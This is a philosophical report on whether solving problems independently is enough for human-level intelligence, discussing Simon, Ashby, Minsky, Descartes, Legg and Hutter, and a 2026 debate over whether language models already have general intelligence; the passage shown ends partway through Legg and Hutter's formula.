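# Is Solving Problems Independently Enough for Human-Level Intelligence?

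## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Problem solving is one of the oldest tests of intelligence. Psychologists have set puzzles for cats, apes and people for over a century. In the 1950s, the first researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) wrote programs to prove theorems because they thought a machine that could solve difficult problems might count as intelligent. An animal, child or machine that works out an answer without help seems to have some intelligence, but it is much less clear whether that intelligence is human-level. People handle an enormous variety of problems, including many that nobody prepared them for, and they also decide which problems to work on.

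In this report, *minimal intelligence* means the ability to solve at least some problems independently, and *full intelligence* means human-level intelligence. Neither is an established term. The *sufficiency claim* is that independent problem solving is enough for intelligence, which is a modest claim about minimal intelligence but a bold one about full intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence* similarly separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether their intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. It links the level of a thing's thinking to breadth, meaning the variety of content it can conceive and of thought processes it can use.

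Definitions of intelligence do not settle the question. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and the psychologist W. V. Bingham defined it in 1937 as the ability to solve new ones. Neither definition requires breadth, but others do. A statement signed by 52 experts describes a "very general mental capability" that includes solving problems among other abilities, and Legg and Hutter themselves measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. None of the definitions mentions choosing which problem to work on. This omission is weak evidence that the choice lies outside intelligence, because several of the psychologists in the collection (Binet, Terman, Wechsler) built intelligence tests, where the test-taker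 is given the problems.

### What a problem is

In everyday terms, a person has a problem when they want something and do not immediately know how to get it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose joint work from the 1950s on shaped both AI and the psychology of thinking, put this idea in a form a computer could handle. In their account, a problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of permitted moves that lead from one state to another. Solving it means finding a sequence of moves from the start to the goal.

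The Tower of Hanoi is the standard example. A stack of discs sits on one of three spindles, and the solver must move the whole stack to another spindle, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. Four discs allow 3⁴ = 81 arrangements and five allow 243. These numbers are small, but Simon and Newell reported in *Human Problem Solving* that most people find the five-disc version very difficult.

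*The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) gives the notation used in automated planning. S is the set of possible states, A is the set of available actions, and γ is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A problem is a triple (Σ, s₀, g), where Σ = (S, A, γ) describes the domain, s₀ is the starting state and g is the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions α₁, α₂, …, αₙ that leads from s₀ to a state where g holds.

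Most problems have too many possible states to check them all, so solvers have to search selectively. Simon and Newell's subjects worked on the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways of assigning the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters, but many people finish in ten minutes or less. They begin with the column they know most about, D + D, where 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and a carry of 1. Continuing in that way fixes E, R, A, L and G without guessing, which leaves three letters to try out. A rule of thumb like "take the most constrained column next" is a *heuristic*. Newell and Simon (1976) identified intelligence with this kind of selection, writing that for a system with limited resources it consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". In the same passage they describe the system as "presented with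 a problem", so intelligence in this sense begins only after the problem has been chosen.

Puzzles of this sort are *well-defined*. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) calls such problems "well structured" and lists their characteristics. There is a definite test for a proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. The solver can represent the start, the goal, the states in between, the moves that connect them, and anything else it may learn about the problem. If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the representation accurately reflects the laws of nature. All this takes only a practical amount of computation.

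*Ill-defined* problems lack some of these features. Simon's example is an architect designing a house from scratch. There is no fixed test for a good house, and nobody could list in advance all the shapes and materials the architect might consider (Simon's own list includes camel hides and ice). Drawings are also only a rough guide to how the finished building will turn out. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

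Simon's main point, however, was that no sharp line divides well-defined problems from ill-defined ones. Chess has exact rules, but no player can compute the best move, so players estimate roughly how good positions are and revise the problem each time the opponent replies. He thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-defined problems, only ill-defined ones that someone has formalised for a solver. If he is right, reaching a correct solution often takes two steps, formalising the problem and then solving it, and the solver may have done only the second.

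### Noticing, formulating, selecting, solving

Suppose a town's bus service is failing. Someone first has to *notice* the problem. Passenger numbers have fallen for two years, but the clerk who files them every month may not see the decline.

Someone also has to *formulate* the problem. The timetable may assume empty roads, there may be too few drivers, or the hospital may have moved to the edge of town, where no bus goes. Each diagnosis brings a different starting state, goal and set of moves, such as redrawing the timetable, raising drivers' pay or extending a route.

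The council also has a leaking school roof and a blocked flood drain, and money for only one repair this year. It *selects* a problem when it puts the buses ahead of the roof and the drain. A planner who is told to cover five routes with twelve buses and no wait longer than twenty minutes *solves* the problem by producing a timetable that does so.

These activities need not come in that order. A council may choose to work on the buses before anyone knows what is wrong with them, then drop them when the diagnosis turns out to be expensive. Psychologists use *problem finding* as an umbrella term for noticing, formulating and selecting problems. The term is useful, but it can blur the difference between noticing and selecting, which matters later in this report. For example, the clerk who notices the falling numbers may not know whether buses should come before drains.

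Simon and Newell discuss a puzzle that shows how much the formulation of a problem can affect its difficulty. A tennis club has 109 entrants for a knockout tournament and wants the draw that needs the fewest matches. Comparing all the possible draws would be hopeless, but someone who considers how many players remain after each match will see that every match eliminates exactly one, so any draw takes 108 matches.

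Simon and Newell rejected the view, which cases like this have tempted people to hold, that the real thinking is over once a problem is set up. They pointed out that a person given a series of chess problems, or a series of letter sums, can reuse the set-up from one problem to the next. If setting up were all the work, every problem after the first would be trivial, and people do not find it so. This defeats the extreme version of the view, but it leaves open how the work divides between setting up a problem and solving it. Simon conceded that there was merit in the view that much of the effort goes into giving problems structure and only a fraction into solving them. Looking back four decades later in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Ohlsson (2012) judged heuristic search still central to what psychologists understand about unfamiliar problems, but "seriously incomplete", because it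 does not explain where people get their problem spaces (their internal representations of a task) and their search strategies.

Cox goes further and doubts that the standard triple captures a problem at all. In a common planning exercise, a program starts with three blocks on a table and has the goal of putting block A on block B. The program can find the moves, but only the researcher knows the reason, if there is one, for putting A on B. Cox calls this a puzzle. If the blocks are instead the walls of a house, and the piece to go on top is a roof that will keep the rain out, there is a problem, because somebody is worse off if water gets into the living space. He would define a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions, and he wants systems that recognise such situations, explain what caused them and form a goal that removes the cause. That list covers noticing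 and formulating. Selecting is a separate stage in the software he describes, where the program picks a goal and commits to it. By Cox's definition, the bus planner who is given twelve buses and five routes on a sheet of paper, and knows nothing of the hospital, has a puzzle.

### Independence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists self-direction among the things that make a machine seem intelligent. An electronic calculator is a better candidate for intelligence than an abacus, because a person has to move the beads on an abacus. Similarly, a solver is *independent* when it works out the solution itself instead of receiving it from a helper, a designer or a stored answer.

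Solving a problem independently obviously excludes getting help during the task. If a supervisor looks over every draft of the bus timetable and points out which route still fails, the supervisor has done some of the solving. It also excludes using a memorised answer. If the planner reuses a timetable that worked in exactly these conditions ten years ago, the buses run without anyone's help, but the planner has not solved a problem. This fits the everyday definition of a problem, since a person who knows at once what to do does not have one. Ohlsson accordingly treats problem solving as the solving of unfamiliar problems. The answer alone therefore cannot show whether a solver was independent, and one also needs to know something of what the solver had met before.

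Methods that someone else supplied are harder to judge. A planner who learned a scheduling technique at college still has to apply it to these roads and these buses. If borrowed methods disqualified a solver, hardly any human would ever solve anything independently, because people learn arithmetic and most of their other techniques from others. But a method can be so complete that following it is clerical work, and then most of the credit belongs to whoever devised it. In the letter sum, a pupil who discovers the rule of starting with the most constrained column has done more than one who got the rule from a teacher, and both have done more than one who copies down the digits. Independence therefore comes in degrees, and it seems better to ask how much work the solver still had to do than whether the solver had any help.

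Independence in this sense does not include choosing the problem. The planner may work unaided on a timetable that the council ordered. Some writers use the related term "autonomy" more broadly. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines it as an agent's ability to choose its own goals and to pursue them without outside interference, and Cox holds that a genuinely autonomous system would infer its own new goals. The narrower sense of independence is worth keeping because, if it included choosing problems, nothing could solve problems independently without also choosing them, and whether choosing adds anything to independent solving would be settled by definition.

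### The argument, step by step

One more term is necessary. *Generality* is competence across many different kinds of problem, including kinds that nobody prepared the solver for. The argument against the bold version of the sufficiency claim then runs:

1. A system that solves at least some problems independently has minimal intelligence.
2. Full intelligence requires generality and problem selection as well as solving.
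3. A system can solve problems independently and yet lack generality, or problem selection, or both.
4. So solving problems independently is not enough for full intelligence.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Step 1 is a concession to the other side. It could not be false if it were only a definition, so its substantive claim must be that the ability counts as intelligence at all. Some critics deny this because a machine might reach its solutions by recall or brute force, without intelligence. Denying step 1 does not support the sufficiency claim, because the claim would then fail for minimal intelligence too.

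Step 3 looks easy to defend only because minimal intelligence requires solving just *some* problems. A program that only makes bus timetables meets that requirement, but it can't solve problems with drains and never considers whether the buses are worth the money. If the requirement rises to solving as many kinds of problem as people can, it includes generality. I suspect that a defender of the sufficiency claim for full intelligence would do best to adopt this stronger requirement, which would leave selection as the main point of dispute. Even then, step 3 could be challenged, because deciding which problem to take up may itself be a problem, with a starting state, a goal and moves. A good enough solver could then do the selecting too, and would lack nothing that full intelligence requires.

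Other opponents reject step 2. Some hold that solving a wide range of problems without help is all there is to human-level intelligence. Others grant that people choose their goals but attribute that choice to motivation. On their view, intelligence is only instrumental intelligence, a skill at choosing means to given goals. Those who think that generality is missing, and those who think that problem selection is missing, deny none of the steps, and each camp needs only its own half of step 2. If full intelligence requires generality and some independent solver lacks it, the conclusion holds whether or not full intelligence also requires problem selection. The same argument works for problem selection without generality. An opponent of the conclusion therefore has to rebut both requirements. Experiments on current AI systems bear mainly on step 3, since they can show whether solvers with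 these gaps exist and how large the gaps are.

### Other ways of dividing intelligence

Rosenbloom, a longtime AI researcher, divides intelligence into three nested levels. *Immediate intelligence* is the ability to choose the best action here and now, given one's sensations, memories and goals. *Cumulative intelligence* adds learning over a lifetime. *Full-spectrum intelligence* adds many traits he associates with people, including generality, awareness, the ability to imagine possible futures, feelings, purposes, language, collaboration and education. He admits that any such list is somewhat ad hoc.

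Immediate intelligence loosely resembles minimal intelligence in that it takes goals as given and doesn't require breadth. But Rosenbloom counts imagining possible futures, which he says underlies problem solving and planning, as a trait of the full-spectrum level, so a solver that thinks several moves ahead already has part of what defines that level. His list of full-spectrum traits also doesn't quite match step 2. It includes generality, which he explains as the ability to work on a broad range of goals, usually a range comparable to a person's. It covers choosing one's own goals only indirectly, through the definition of autonomy he uses to explain what rights are.

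His scheme also shows that "human-level" is ambiguous. Rosenbloom uses the phrase to mean ability comparable to people's, which can apply at any of the three levels. A machine might match people at choosing actions in the moment but lack their other abilities. One person could then say the machine has human-level intelligence and another could deny it, while both agree about everything the machine does. Full intelligence, in the sense used in step 2, is the more demanding reading.

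Rosenbloom's list includes feelings, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as separate from intelligence. Intelligence concerns what a system can represent, work out and do, whereas consciousness concerns whether it feels anything. Philosophers disagree about whether either can exist without the other. A finding about problem solving also cannot settle a system's moral status, meaning what others owe it, because some harms depend on being rational and others on being able to suffer.

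In 1928, the German philosopher Max Scheler ranked the psychic powers of living things in *Die Stellung des Menschen im Kosmos* ("The Human Place in the Cosmos"). Wunsch's *Zur Standardkritik an Schelers Anthropologie und ihren Grenzen* (2011) lists the four stages: *Gefühlsdrang*, a vital urge that even plants have; instinct; associative memory; and *praktische Intelligenz*, practical intelligence. Scheler attributed practical intelligence to the "higher animals", including apes. He placed what he called the essential difference between human and animal in *Geist*, usually translated as "spirit", which he connected with freedom and the capacity to regard things as objects.

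Scheler puts practical intelligence at the top of his ladder, and spirit is not a further rung on it, so his distinction between the two is not the one between minimal and full intelligence. He gives "human" two senses. In the zoologist's sense, humans are vertebrates and close relatives of the chimpanzee. In the other sense, humans stand opposed to all animals equally, to the chimpanzee as much as to a single-celled pond creature, even though human and chimpanzee are far more like each other than either is like the pond creature. A follower of Scheler could thus agree that a mere problem solver lacks what is distinctively human and still deny that any intelligence is missing. Such a person would reject step 2 for a reason unrelated to how much the solver can solve.

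## The case that solving problems is enough

People defend two versions of the claim that solving problems is enough for intelligence. In the modest version, "intelligence" means solving hard problems, so anything that solves them has at least minimal intelligence. In the ambitious version, a system that solves enough kinds of problems well enough also has full intelligence, even if it never chooses a problem for itself.

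### Minsky's usage

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky offers "the ability to solve hard problems" as a definition of intelligence to an imaginary critic who keeps asking for one. He thinks authors should use words as other people do, and this is what he takes people to mean by "intelligence." He does not claim to have discovered what intelligence is.

The critic then points out that people needed a lot of intelligence to build the pyramids, but tiny coral reef animals build on a far larger scale. Minsky answers that the animals only seem to solve the problem. No bird discovers how to fly and no beaver works out how to build a dam, because each follows procedures that evolution built into its brain. In that case, the critic says, evolution must be intelligent. Minsky disagrees because people also use the word "intelligent" to emphasise speed and efficiency, and evolution is extremely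 slow.

These answers add two conditions to the original phrase. The solver must be independent, in that it does the solving itself, and it must be reasonably quick. But a machine that solved only one kind of hard problem, assigned by somebody else, would still qualify. His usage therefore supports the claim that solving problems is enough for minimal intelligence, but leaves open whether it is enough for full intelligence.

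It is also weak support, because Minsky expected the meaning of the word to keep changing. A little later he calls "intelligence" our name for the problem-solving processes in the mind that we don't yet understand, and compares it to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear once explored. If people use the word that way, their usage can't settle a dispute about a new kind of machine, because each person's verdict would depend on how well they think they understand the machine.

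### Ashby's black box

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued for the modest view in 1956. His argument begins with the idea that solving a problem means picking a suitable item from a set of possibilities. Solving a puzzle about the apples in John's sack means picking one number from all the possible numbers, and solving a word puzzle means picking one arrangement of letters. Ashby found it difficult to think of any problem, playful or serious, that could not be described this way. He called the skill "appropriate selection", which refers to selecting an answer and is different from problem selection.

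Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) argued that merely producing possibilities takes no intelligence. In its example, a doodling child happens to write cos²x + sin²x = 1. The equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 characters, there are 50¹³, or roughly 2⁷³, possible strings, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode this one. Ashby then imagines reading the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, and calculates that the equation's sequence occurs more than a hundred thousand times a second in a cubic centimetre of air. The child is not a mathematician, because he would just as readily write that the sum equals 2. As he learns, he stops writing the wrong versions, and so becomes less productive and more selective.

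According to Ashby, intelligence tests score the skill of appropriate selection. In one test for young children, the tester lines up a model car, a dog and a shoe, hides the dog under a cover and asks what is there. The child has to select "dog" from all the words it knows. Ashby suggested that intellectual power may be the same as the power of appropriate selection. If a talking black box, a device whose insides nobody can inspect, persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems, he thought we could hardly deny that it showed the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

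The step about tests is the weakest, because test-takers do not choose their problems, so their scores cannot measure skill at choosing them. Ashby's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. He wrote of a "behavioural equivalent", and in the amplifier paper he declined to discuss the "real" nature of intelligence, since "we have problems and we want answers". The sufficiency claim is about whether the box is really intelligent, which someone who wants answers may not care about.

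Ashby had a good reply to the familiar doubt that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. When a gardener chooses a sieve, the sieve still does the work of picking out the stones. He also described the homeostat, a machine that searched for its own stable settings. It had four linked boxes with needles, and whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, it changed the conditions inside the boxes until they did. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without knowing in advance which would work, so the homeostat did at least some of the selecting itself.

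The black box is a harder case because the argument is based only on its answers. Ashby argues in *What is an intelligent machine?* that a selector can do better than chance only by receiving and processing information, so a reliable black box must have got its information from somewhere. It solved the problems independently if it received evidence and worked out the answers, but not if somebody stored the answers in it. Ashby's test cannot distinguish these cases, whereas Minsky's reply about beavers depends on distinguishing them.

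The argument also leaves people to choose the problem. In Ashby's main example, people specify a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine then looks for a way to organise society that meets those conditions. Ashby measures each party's contribution in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. If he is deciding between two plumbers and picks Green, he makes a one-bit selection. The secretary who finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

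The number of bits depends on how many alternatives one counts. This is a problem for a defender of the sufficiency claim who might take the count to show that deciding what to do is a small part of the work. Ashby himself says that when people specify a society, the size of their selection depends on what else they could have asked for, which is almost anything. Somebody also had to think of Brown and Green before anyone could choose between them. The glossary entry *Intelligence*, from Principia Cybernetica Web, counts both drawing suitable distinctions and choosing among the things distinguished as parts of intelligence, and notes that Ashby dealt largely with the choosing.

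### Slime moulds and hard problems

Some slime moulds, which are simple organisms without brains, can find the shortest path through a maze. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) uses them, along with mice that get through mazes in a split second, to question whether solving simple problems is much evidence of intelligence. Even if such creatures finish a maze faster than a person would, nobody concludes that they are more intelligent than people. If solving some problems independently is enough for minimal intelligence, almost anything alive may qualify.

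A defender can accept this and say that intelligence comes in degrees. Slime moulds have a little, mice have more, and people have a great deal. Minimal intelligence is supposed to be a low bar, so a slime mould can meet it and still be far less intelligent than a person. This reply seems right to me for minimal intelligence, but the defender still has to explain why a slime mould that solves a maze quickly is less intelligent than a person who solves it slowly. Performance on the maze can't explain that, and the obvious candidate is the range of other problems the person can solve. Breadth then helps determine how intelligent something is, even if it isn't needed for being intelligent at all.

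Minsky's reply about beavers applies less well to slime moulds. A slime mould inherits its way of exploring, but in a laboratory it may face a maze that none of its ancestors met, so it can't have inherited the route. It still has to do some of the solving itself, though perhaps not much.

The other option is to count only hard or "complex" problems. Joseph Chen examines this definition using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition should stay close to the ordinary concept, be exact, be useful to science and be simple. The complex-problem definition is simple. It also has some support from research on people, since a meta-analysis he cites found a correlation of 0.43 between tests of complex problem solving and intelligence tests. Its worst failing, he argues, is that "complex" is inexact. Researchers have no agreed standard of complexity, and the same problem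 can be complex for one solver and easy for another. This is true of the simulated worlds psychologists often use, such as a shop that a person must run to reach a revenue target. Complexity is even harder to compare when one of the solvers is a machine with quite different hardware.

Minsky's word "hard" has the same problem, because it doesn't reliably exclude the cases it was meant to exclude. If it means hard for people, a pocket calculator qualifies, because it can multiply large numbers that most people can't multiply in their heads. A slime mould that solves a maze may qualify if "hard" means hard for the solver, since the maze may be as hard as anything the mould ever deals with.

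This is a serious problem for Joseph Chen's purpose, which is to compare the intelligence of people and AI systems. It is less serious for someone who only wants to know whether solving problems shows some intelligence, since a vague word can still have clear cases. His other complaint matters more for full intelligence. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players at chess and Go but could do nothing else. The complex-problem definition doesn't settle whether a system that solves one problem superbly is more intelligent than one that solves many fairly well, and anyone who wants to argue from solving problems to human-level intelligence needs an answer.

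### Broad and deep solving

Defenders of the ambitious view point to breadth, mostly that of language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can respond to questions on almost any subject. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares them to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but people could program it for many kinds of task, so historians count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On this analogy, a machine can be general long before it is good at everything.

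In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a fuller case in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argue that current language models already have general intelligence of the kind people have. They take general intelligence to be sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means competence in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within those domains.

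The standard for "sufficient" comes from human cases. People are the clearest examples of general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. The authors admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. Their definition easily excludes calculators and slime moulds, which are problem cases for the modest view, because both lack breadth.

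Erika Johnson's account for the university (2026) lists four things that the authors do not require of a generally intelligent system. It does not have to be perfect, since people make mistakes even in their own specialties, or master every field, since no individual does. It also does not have to work like a human brain, or surpass people, which would make it a superintelligence. On this view, someone who denies that a model has general intelligence because it sometimes states falsehoods is holding it to a higher standard than they hold people.

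The authors then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In that test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. Johnson reports that in one such test, in March 2025, the judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers and did not think the third was necessary, because very few people reach it either.

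The step from this evidence to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. We credit other people with intelligence because it explains what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. Each further success adds to the evidence. A rival explanation is that the models merely recombine patterns from their training text. Critics who hold this view expect the models to fail on truly new problems, so every success on such a problem counts against it. The authors conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models.

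The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the inference in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He agrees that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but points out that the best explanation depends on everything else we know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a fruit grew on a plant. If she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, we know that engineers built language models and that the models did not grow up or go to school as people do. Maudlin thinks it is reasonable, and not a bias against machines, to let that knowledge affect what we conclude from their answers.

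The same test result can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poorer evidence in a machine, for example if the machine has seen the answers before. This weakens the appeal to fair treatment, but it doesn't show that the models lack intelligence. The authors need to rule out other explanations for the models' success, and cannot rely on matching scores alone. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus dispute the inference in a published reply, which a later section discusses along with other doubts about whether solving problems shows even minimal intelligence.

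### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues accept that full intelligence requires generality, not just the ability to solve some problems, and they argue that current models meet this requirement. Step 2 of the four-step argument set out earlier requires both generality and problem selection, and they reject only the problem selection requirement.

The authors grant that the models of early 2026 did not form independent goals or start work unprompted. Even coding agents, which could write features and fix bugs without supervision, typically began only when a user gave them a task. The authors' reply, which Daily Nous readers discussed at length, is that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, whom the ancient Greeks consulted about the future, and ask us to imagine the Oracle as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked.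 In their view, such a system would be intelligent even though it never set itself a goal. They add that we should not confuse intelligence with autonomy, although people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

The comparison has some force. Suppose a being speaks only when asked a question, and always answers correctly, whether the question is about medicine, bridges or Greek grammar. Most people would call it highly intelligent, and it would be odd to withdraw the word on learning that it never asks questions of its own. So problem selection does not seem necessary for every kind of intelligence. In the Greek story, however, the god Apollo supplies the answers and his priestess passes them on, so she would not be solving anything independently. The comparison doesn't specify where the Oracle's answers come from, and it holds only if the Oracle works them out itself.

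But the question is whether the Oracle has *full* intelligence. Will Conner, another reader of the post, complained that the examples given to support a claim about general intelligence show only intelligence. He meant the disembodied aliens and brains in vats, but the complaint applies equally to the Oracle. Conner sketched a rival view, which he called plausible but did not endorse: a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals when its situation changes, and pursue them flexibly. The Oracle does not meet the requirement to form new goals. Someone who holds this view can agree that the Oracle is brilliant and still say that it lacks part of the intelligence people have.

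The paper's additional remarks don't answer Conner. The warning not to confuse intelligence with autonomy assumes that the two are separate, which he denies. And autonomy could matter for general intelligence as well as for moral responsibility.

The comment's own definition causes a further difficulty. It starts from the common idea that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Daniel Story, also writing under the post, noticed that the comment later dismisses the demand for a body as an "anthropocentric bias", despite defining general intelligence by reference to humans. The same tension affects problem selection. When a town council decides to repair the school roof before the drains, its members are thinking, so the decision seems to be a cognitive task people can do. If so, the comment needs to justify leaving it out.

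They could reply that even a universal human trait may be inessential to intelligence. People ordinarily move about and handle things, but the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, was no less intelligent for being unable to do so. This reply is better than saying that "almost all" allows for gaps because no individual can do everything. Those gaps vary from person to person, since some people cannot do algebra and others cannot write a decent letter, but nearly every adult decides what to work on.

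Hawking's case supports leaving out movement but not autonomy because, as Conner observed, Hawking acted autonomously throughout his life. Extending the argument to autonomy would require a comparable case of someone who no longer chose any problems but whose intelligence was plainly intact, or an independent reason to treat the choice of goals as a matter of motivation, which a later section considers. The Oracle is meant to be such a case, but people who disagree about whether intelligence requires choosing problems will also disagree about whether the Oracle has human-level intelligence.

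### From general intelligence to AGI

The philosopher P. D. Magnus raises a different objection, about the question Chen and colleagues chose to ask. In his blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), he objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He says the term AGI came into use because people had begun to call all sorts of machine learning "AI" and needed a name for something beyond it. Many now use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", and it brings to mind the talking robots of science fiction. Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but a reader who hears that AGI has arrived may still think they claimed much more than they did.

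This part of the worry is easy to address by dropping the term AGI and claiming only that language models solve many kinds of problem about as well as capable people do. The argument would be the same, although the headline would attract less attention.

Magnus also doubts that general intelligence is a single thing. He thinks the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat it as one, and he describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities. On this view, AI has it in one sense but not in another. Psychologists have a technical notion of general intelligence, based on how people's scores on different tests vary together. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without reference to that work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some people think even humans lack general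 intelligence, but set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

If Magnus is right, human-level intelligence may not be a single thing, which is a problem for the ambitious view that broad and deep problem-solving is enough for it. It is also a problem for the opposing view. Someone who says that a tireless, wide-ranging solver falls short of human-level intelligence because it never picks its own problems has to explain why that ability, out of all those grouped under intelligence, is essential.

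## The case that generality is missing

Pocket calculators and the chess machine Deep Blue beat people at one kind of problem and can do little else. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) argues that Deep Blue was limited even within chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion Deep Blue beat in 1997, would still be a formidable player, but the machine would be useless until people reworked it.

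These machines are good evidence for half of step 3, the claim that something can solve problems independently and still lack generality. The calculator is a debatable example because it only follows a procedure its designers built in, but Deep Blue searched through positions that nobody had prepared answers for. The open question is therefore whether full intelligence requires generality, as step 2 claims. Even if human-level intelligence is a grab bag of abilities, as Magnus thinks, generality has a better claim than most to be included, because it concerns how widely the other abilities apply.

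### A universal instrument

The argument dates back at least to 1637, when Descartes asked in *Discourse on the method* how anyone could tell a real person from a machine built to look and act like one. He proposed two tests, conversation and range of ability. A machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it could never arrange words to suit whatever people said to it. It might also do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted only from the arrangement of its parts. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement for each action, and he concluded that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

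He made the same argument about animals. Many outdo people at certain tasks but show no ability at all at others. If their successes came from reason, he argued, they would have more of it than any person and would surpass us in everything. He concluded that they had no reason at all, and compared them to a clock, which keeps time more accurately than people can.

This goes too far. It assumes that anything with reason can use it equally well everywhere, which people can't do. A brilliant lawyer may be a hopeless navigator. But a weaker version of the inference is sound. When a thing performs superbly at one task and can't even begin related ones, the likeliest explanation is that somebody, or evolution, prepared it for that task, as a clockmaker builds a clock to keep accurate time. Breadth is therefore useful evidence of independence, and may also be part of full intelligence.

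Descartes's prediction about machines has held up badly. He assumed that each action needs its own mechanism, but a programmable computer can use the same parts to play chess and run a payroll. Language models now give apt replies to most of what people type, which is roughly what his first test required. His standard for reason could still be right even though he was wrong about what machines could do.

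The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* names the philosopher Keith Gunderson as one of the first to see Turing's test foreshadowed in Descartes. In Turing's original version, the imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side. Gunderson parodied the game in a 1964 paper. In his version, an interrogator puts his foot through a hole in a wall, somebody steps on his toe, and he has to judge whether it was a man or a woman. If a box that drops a rock on the toe replaces one of the players, the interrogator may do no better than before. The box then plays the game successfully, but we learn nothing interesting about rocks from its success.

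Gunderson also compared the test's defenders to a salesman who calls his vacuum cleaner all-purpose but shows only that it picks up dust. A sensible customer would ask what else it does. In Gunderson's view, thinking covers many activities, and success at one game is only one example.

The objection works well against chess and arithmetic, but less well against the imitation game, because the interrogator can ask about anything, including both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the machine has to survive questioning, over many trials, by someone who knows that one of the two players is a machine. A program that could do only one narrow task would soon be identified as the machine. The game therefore tests a wide range of abilities, although only for tasks that people can carry out in words.

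### Adding up performance across environments

Descartes and Gunderson do not say how much breadth is enough or how to compare two systems that are good at different things. Legg and Hutter offer a formula for comparing such systems. In their setting, the environment responds to each action an agent takes with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

They illustrate this with a guessing game. Two coins are in the air, and the player must guess whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins the coins. With fair coins exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. The formula is

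Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that sets the chances of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
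- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The limit on total reward provides a way to compare agents that learn at different speeds. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, averages 0.2, and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 they are 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much late rewards count. Legg and Hutter let this vary by environment, since each has a fixed total reward to spread over time.

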